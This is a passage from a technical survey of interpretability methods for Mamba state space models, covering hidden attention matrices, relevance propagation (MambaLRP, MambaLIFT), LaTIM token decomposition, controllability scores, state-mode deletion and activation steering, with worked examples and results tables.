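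| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

If every input is 1, the last row gives an output of 1.75, the same as running the scan.

In softmax attention, every weight is positive and each row adds up to 1. The last row here adds up to 1.75, and a negative B̄ or C would make some weights negative. An attention head can match a query to a key at any distance, but in Mamba every token in between multiplies the weight by another factor below 1. In the vision models that Ali and colleagues examined, the image patches closest to the classification token had the most influence on it.

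The size of the state also limits the patterns in the matrix. Information about the first 100 tokens reaches later tokens only through the channel's state, which typically has 16 numbers, so the 100 weights in every later token's row are a mixture of the same 16 patterns. By contrast, an attention head with suitable keys can put nearly all its weight on any one of the 100 tokens.

Mamba also has far more matrices to examine than a transformer. An attention layer in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, has 3, one for each head. A layer of the comparable Vision Mamba has 384, one for each channel, and each is a sum of separate matrices for the individual state numbers. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one map per layer. Weights of 1 and −1 in two channels then cancel, so the map can miss a token that both channels use.

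### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix describes the scan exactly, but the scan is only part of a Mamba block. The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens into each u before the scan, and the gate rescales each output after it.

The matrix also omits selection, which is less obvious. Suppose token 2 in the example has a transition of 0.01 instead of 0.5, so that it erases most of what token 1 wrote. The weight of token 1 in the last output falls from 0.25 to 0.005. Token 2 caused this drop, but its column shows only what it wrote to the state. If a sentence in a prompt erased an operator's instruction from the state, the matrix would show that the instruction had little influence, but not which sentence erased it.

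Attention matrices have a milder version of this problem. A token whose key strongly matches the query takes weight away from the other tokens, but it does not erase their stored keys and values.

Ali and colleagues tested their maps by masking the pixels of ImageNet photographs in order of relevance. If a map is right, masking the most relevant pixels first should quickly reduce a classifier's accuracy, and masking the least relevant first should have little effect on it. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over masked shares from 10% to 90%. Rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers, and attribution also uses gradients for the predicted class.

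| Map | Mamba, most relevant first | Mamba, least relevant first | Transformer, most relevant first | Transformer, least relevant first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 34.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 | 20.6 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 48.1 |

The order of masking mattered for every map, so the hidden matrices contain information about what the model uses. For Mamba, the gap between the two orders was about 23 points with either rollout or attribution. For the transformer, the gap was 33 points with attribution. Ali and colleagues warn against using these figures to call one model more explainable than another, because the models may also differ in how much masking patches hurts their performance.

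### Relevance that adds up

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) traced influence through the whole network instead of one scan. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The total should stay the same at every layer, a requirement called conservation. A simple way to divide the score is to multiply each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, but in Mamba this breaks conservation in three places.

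One is the SiLU activation, xσ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. At x = −2 the output is −0.24, but the gradient times the input is +0.18, so even the sign is wrong. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, which restores −0.24.

The gate also causes a mismatch between the output and the gradient times the input, because it multiplies two functions of the same input. If the functions are 2x and 3x, the output at x = 1 is 6, but the gradient times the input is 12. MambaLRP corrects this by halving the gradient times the input.

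The last is the scan, where the input also determines Ā, B̄ and C. MambaLRP holds all three constant at their values on the actual text. Relevance then passes through the scan in proportion to α_ij u_j, the hidden attention weight times the input. So, like the hidden attention matrix, MambaLRP gives a token no credit for erasing others.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored each explanation by removing input features in its ranked order, then in reverse, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's output score. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.72, the attribution method of Ali and colleagues scored 2.68, and the plain gradient method scored about zero, no better than a random ranking. On short medical biographies with a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 7.08 and the method of Ali and colleagues scored 5.33.

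Holding the scan's matrices constant made the largest difference. Without that step, the ImageNet score fell from 4.72 to 0.14, compared with 4.02 without the gate correction and 4.62 without the SiLU correction. So explanations that ignored selection ranked the inputs much better than those that included its gradient. This may be because the gradient describes only tiny changes to the input, and removing a word or patch is a large change.

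The method can also reveal when a model is right for the wrong reason. For one ImageNet photograph, MambaLRP showed that a watermark in Chinese had influenced the prediction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also had a language model find a passkey hidden among repeated sentences, and checked whether the most relevant tokens were at the key's position. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this check does not count a correct answer if the model got it from irrelevant text.

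### When relevance and interventions disagree

Conservation ensures that relevance adds up to the output, but not that removing a part would change the output by that part's relevance. Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested this on VMamba, a family of vision models, in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Their method explains the difference between the output score and the score for a reference image. Unlike MambaLRP, it assigns some of the relevance to selection. When two quantities that multiply each other both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them.

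The relevance added up to the score difference almost to machine precision. Kakati and Puhan then replaced one mechanism at a time with its value for the reference image and measured how far the score fell. The table shows the rank correlation between each mechanism's relevance and that fall, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

| Mechanism | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Content written to the state | 0.29 |
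| Selection (step size, B and C together) | −0.09 |
| State carried from earlier steps | −0.11 |
| Whole scan module | 0.24 |

The problem is clearest for memory, where the relevance figures did not predict the effect of an intervention. On 250 images, the method attributed an average of 30% of the score difference to the carried state. But when Kakati and Puhan stopped the model from carrying the difference between image and reference through the state, the score for the predicted class rose by 29% of the score difference. The intervention may have put the model in conditions absent from its training, so it is an imperfect test of what memory does in normal use.

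Another limit of conservation is that different explanations can satisfy it. Changing only the rule for passing relevance back through the state gave a second map that also satisfied conservation, but its rank correlation with the original was 0.54.

MambaLIFT ranked pixels slightly better than MambaLRP when grey replaced the removed pixels, scoring 4.16 to MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller VMamba model. The two methods were nearly equal when a blurred version of the image replaced the removed pixels. These results may not carry over to language models, because the VMamba models have one state number per channel and no output gate.

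### Splitting a block's output by token

In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) represent each token's contribution within a given block as a vector, whereas relevance scores give one number per input. LaTIM traces token j through the convolution, scan, gate and output matrix to get T_i(x_j), token j's contribution to the output at token i. Ideally, these contributions add up to the whole output.

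The SiLU after the convolution prevents this, because applying it to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. If two tokens each contribute 1, then SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, and applying SiLU to each part gave the smallest error. The error still grew with depth, from 0.21 on their measure in the first third of a 48-layer model to 0.57 in the last third.

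They also removed this activation from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, which made the split exact for part of the model, and then continued its training. At this size, translation quality was only slightly lower, at 83.3 on a standard scale compared with 83.6 for a model that received the same extra training but kept SiLU.

Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM by comparing its maps with the patterns they expected. A model that copies a string should link each copied token to its original, and a translation model should link each word to its counterpart in the source sentence. The table gives average precision for copying (higher is better) and alignment error for German-to-English translation with the 130-million-parameter models (lower is better).

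| Method | Copying, Mamba | Copying, Mamba-2 | Translation error, Mamba | Translation error, Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined | 0.50 | not defined |
| LaTIM, one layer | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| LaTIM, all layers combined | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

LaTIM was best at finding the copying pattern, especially in Mamba-2. For translation, LaTIM was ahead only for its best single layer. Among methods that explain the whole network, MambaLRP had the lower error.

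A map can look right in these comparisons without reflecting how the model works. A translation model might use a neighbouring word to choose the next one, and a faithful map would then score badly against a dictionary-like alignment. A stronger test would be to remove the tokens that LaTIM marks as important, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for MambaLRP.

The maps are more informative where the model fails. When a prompt contained several keys, each with its own number, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model often returned the wrong number. LaTIM showed that the model did not focus consistently on the right key, but the hidden attention map did not show this. When the task was to find the three most frequent words in a passage, the weight on repeated words faded with distance. This suggests that the model miscounts because it loses information about early occurrences, though Pitorro and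 Treviso did not test this by changing the state.

### Controllability scores

Other tools summarise a token's influence with measures from control theory, such as the controllability and observability Gramians that balanced truncation uses to shrink LTI layers. Mabrok and Zafari published a controllability analysis of vision SSMs in 2026, which Kakati and Puhan describe as using both derivatives and Gramians. *X-VMamba* (2025) defines scores of the same two kinds for image patches. For one state number, its Gramian is

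W = B²/(1 − Ā²)

With B = 1, W is 5.3 when Ā = 0.9 and 1.3 when Ā = 0.5. A patch gets a low score if it adds little to the state, if its effect fades quickly, or if the readout gives it little weight.

The Gramian formula adds up the squared effect of a single input over infinitely many steps with the same Ā. In a selective model, Ā can change at each step. If the next patch erases the state, the true sum for the patch with Ā = 0.9 is close to 1 instead of 5.3. The derivative-based score in X-VMamba avoids this error by multiplying the actual transitions. It also works when components of the state interact, which the Gramian formula does not allow.

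For language models, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) computes an influence score by working backwards from the end of the text, much as one computes an observability Gramian. For a single state number, the Gramian's recurrence is

Q_k = C_k² + Ā_(k+1)² Q_(k+1)

In the three-token example, this gives Q_3 = 1, Q_2 = 1.25 and Q_1 = 1.3125. Q_1 is the sum of the squares in the first column of the hidden attention matrix, 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625. Such a score therefore summarises a column of that matrix in a single backward pass, which takes much less computation than building the matrix for a long text.

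This kind of score also has the matrix's limits, because it takes the transitions as given. It is calculated from the layer's own quantities and predicts what changing a token's input to the scan would do if nothing else changed. Confirming that prediction requires a separate intervention.

### Which state numbers carry the output

Bhattacharya measured how much Mamba uses its state. Each state number, or mode, in a Mamba channel evolves independently, so the channel's output is an exact sum of one contribution per mode plus a term that bypasses the state. The effect on the output of deleting any set of modes can be calculated from the products of their contributions, summed over a stretch of text.

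The products between different modes matter because modes can cancel each other. Suppose two modes contribute (3, 1) and (−3, 0) over two tokens. Deleting only the first causes a squared error of 10, and deleting only the second causes a squared error of 9. Deleting both causes a squared error of 1, because their contributions sum to (0, 1).

Bhattacharya checked the calculation by deleting modes in running models. Over 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of modes kept, the measured error typically differed from the predicted error by about one part in a million. Few interpretability methods predict the result of an intervention so accurately. But the check covers one layer at a time, and the formula does not account for how deleting modes changes the input to every later layer.

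The important modes depended on the text. Bhattacharya kept 8 of the 16 modes in each channel, using either a fixed set chosen from other texts or the most active modes in each stretch of 1,024 tokens. In each model's most affected layer, choosing modes for each stretch roughly halved the error. This held for Mamba models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and Mamba-2. The rate at which modes entered or left the chosen set provided weaker evidence. In a pilot, this turnover was 1.28 times as high between subject areas as within them, below the target of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance.

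To find the cause, Bhattacharya repeated the measurement, each time holding a different token-dependent quantity at its average value. In the table, a ratio of 1 means a fixed set of modes does as well as a set chosen for each text.

| Quantity frozen | Mamba, 130 million | Mamba-2, 780 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| B, which controls writing | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C, which controls reading | 0.84 | 0.90 |
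| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Freezing B removed most of the text's effect on which modes carry the output, while freezing Δ hardly changed it. All the modes in a channel share the same Δ, so Δ mainly controls how much a token writes, and B controls which modes it writes to. This is compatible with Gu and Dao's account, in which Δ controls what a layer keeps and what it ignores. The experiment measured only which modes carry the output, so it does not show that Δ is unimportant for memory.

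Bhattacharya then deleted half the modes throughout each model and measured perplexity, for which a lower value means better predictions.

| Model | All modes | Fixed half | Half chosen from the same text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba, 130 million | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba, 7 billion | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |

The modes in the last column were chosen using the tokens that the model has to predict, so the method can't be used in practice. In the smallest model, choosing modes from the first half of a text and testing them on the second half recovered only 25% of the advantage over a fixed set. Ranking modes by Hankel singular values did slightly worse than ranking them by average energy, which is how the fixed set in the table was chosen. Rules that rely on fixed matrices are much less effective in a selective model.

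These numbers are hard to use in a safety monitor because none of them has a known meaning. The smallest Mamba model has 24 layers, with 1,536 channels per layer and 16 modes per channel, for a total of 589,824 modes. A simple probe could distinguish prose, code and technical text from the modes' energies with 99.7% accuracy, but those categories are easy to tell apart. Nobody could tell from the energies alone whether the model was about to follow a harmful instruction.

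### Steering through a supposed bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to use such analysis to improve a model. They used hidden attention weights to summarise each layer's activations, and a separate analysis of the weights to look for layers that might limit the model's performance. In Mamba-130M, this pointed to layer 20 of 24. They then multiplied selected activations in that layer by 5 or 2 while the model ran, without retraining.

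They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. They also report that Mamba's needle-in-a-haystack score rose from 84% to 92%, and its score on a question-answering task from 66.7% to 76%. They tuned the multipliers on general text, not on the benchmarks, so the gains are less likely to come from overfitting to the tests.

Changing the activations is a causal test, but the results do not support the explanation well. In the table of control experiments, the model steered at layer 20 scores 72.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, the same as the original model. The same intervention in neighbouring layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, so it did less harm at layer 20, but it brought no gain there. Elsewhere, Mohan and colleagues call a 17.5% gain on IFEval the largest of the six, yet they report an average gain of 23.32%, which is impossible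 because an average cannot exceed the largest value.

It is also doubtful that layer 20 is a "bottleneck". The selection procedure picked 668 of 768 subspaces, which appear to be single dimensions of the activation vector, and the intervention amplified 590 of them, which is most of the layer. The layer stood out because its entropy was 1.19, compared with 1.04 in most earlier layers, but higher entropy normally means that computation is spread more evenly across a layer rather than concentrated in a few parameters. Removing layer 20 changed the model's output far more than removing its neighbours did, which shows that the layer is important but not that it is a bottleneck.

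Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long-context tests. They made at least seven changes at once, including a form of sparse attention, and did not test them separately. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the supposed bottleneck had limited the original model.

### Comparing how models recall

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba with transformers on associative recall, a version of the induction task built from pairs. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. They point out that earlier comparisons on such artificial tasks had not used causal interventions.

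A model that answers correctly could bind 3 to C as soon as it reads the pair, or keep the tokens separate and match them only when C returns. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these methods, but changing the state after the pair is read and before C returns can. The patching experiments by Wang and colleagues on Mamba-130m, described earlier, are evidence for early binding in that one model, since the scan received the pair one token after the value.

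Bick and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a mechanism that works on longer pieces of text. They started from the heads critical for retrieval in transformers and in SSMs. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head condenses each answer option into a single token. A later "aggregate" head uses those summaries to retrieve the option the prompt asks for. They found these two stages in both architectures, but the SSMs' patterns were smoother and less clear-cut.

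The limit on the hidden attention matrix may explain part of this difference. Retrieving one option requires giving it a large weight and its neighbours almost none. A softmax can do this for any stored token, while a channel with 16 state numbers has to build that contrast from 16 patterns. If this explanation is right, a few attention layers could handle retrieval while recurrent layers do most of the other processing, which would be consistent with the strong recall of hybrid models.

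Finding the same mechanism in both architectures is useful for safety research, because researchers can use a hypothesis about a transformer to guide their search in a Mamba model. But the same intervention may not work in both, since Sharma and colleagues found no way to cut the link between two tokens as precisely in Mamba as in a transformer.

### Is a linear recurrence easier to understand?

Mamba's scan is linear once its matrices are known, but an attention layer is also linear in its values once its attention weights are known, so this is less of an advantage than it seems. In both architectures, the difficult part is explaining why a given text produces those weights. The explanation involves a query, a key and competition from other keys in a transformer, and every intervening token's effect on the state in Mamba.

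The recurrence allows some measurements that have no close counterpart in a transformer. A researcher can compute exactly how long a value written to the state will last on a given text, and how a layer's output would change without a given set of modes. The state also has a fixed size, so a researcher can list everything there is to measure, however long the text is.

These exact results apply best to the original Mamba. In Mamba-2, which large hybrids such as Nemotron 3 use, a normalisation after the scan mixes the modes, so Bhattacharya's calculation holds only up to the normalisation. Pitorro and Treviso also note that MambaLRP has no version for Mamba-2.

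On the evidence so far, Mamba is no easier to understand than a transformer. Its equations describe part of each layer's arithmetic exactly, but researchers still need interventions to find out what that arithmetic represents. Those interventions are harder to limit to a single token than in a transformer. For a fair test, researchers could train a Mamba model and a transformer on the same text, explain the same behaviour in both, and compare how well each explanation predicts the effect of a new intervention.
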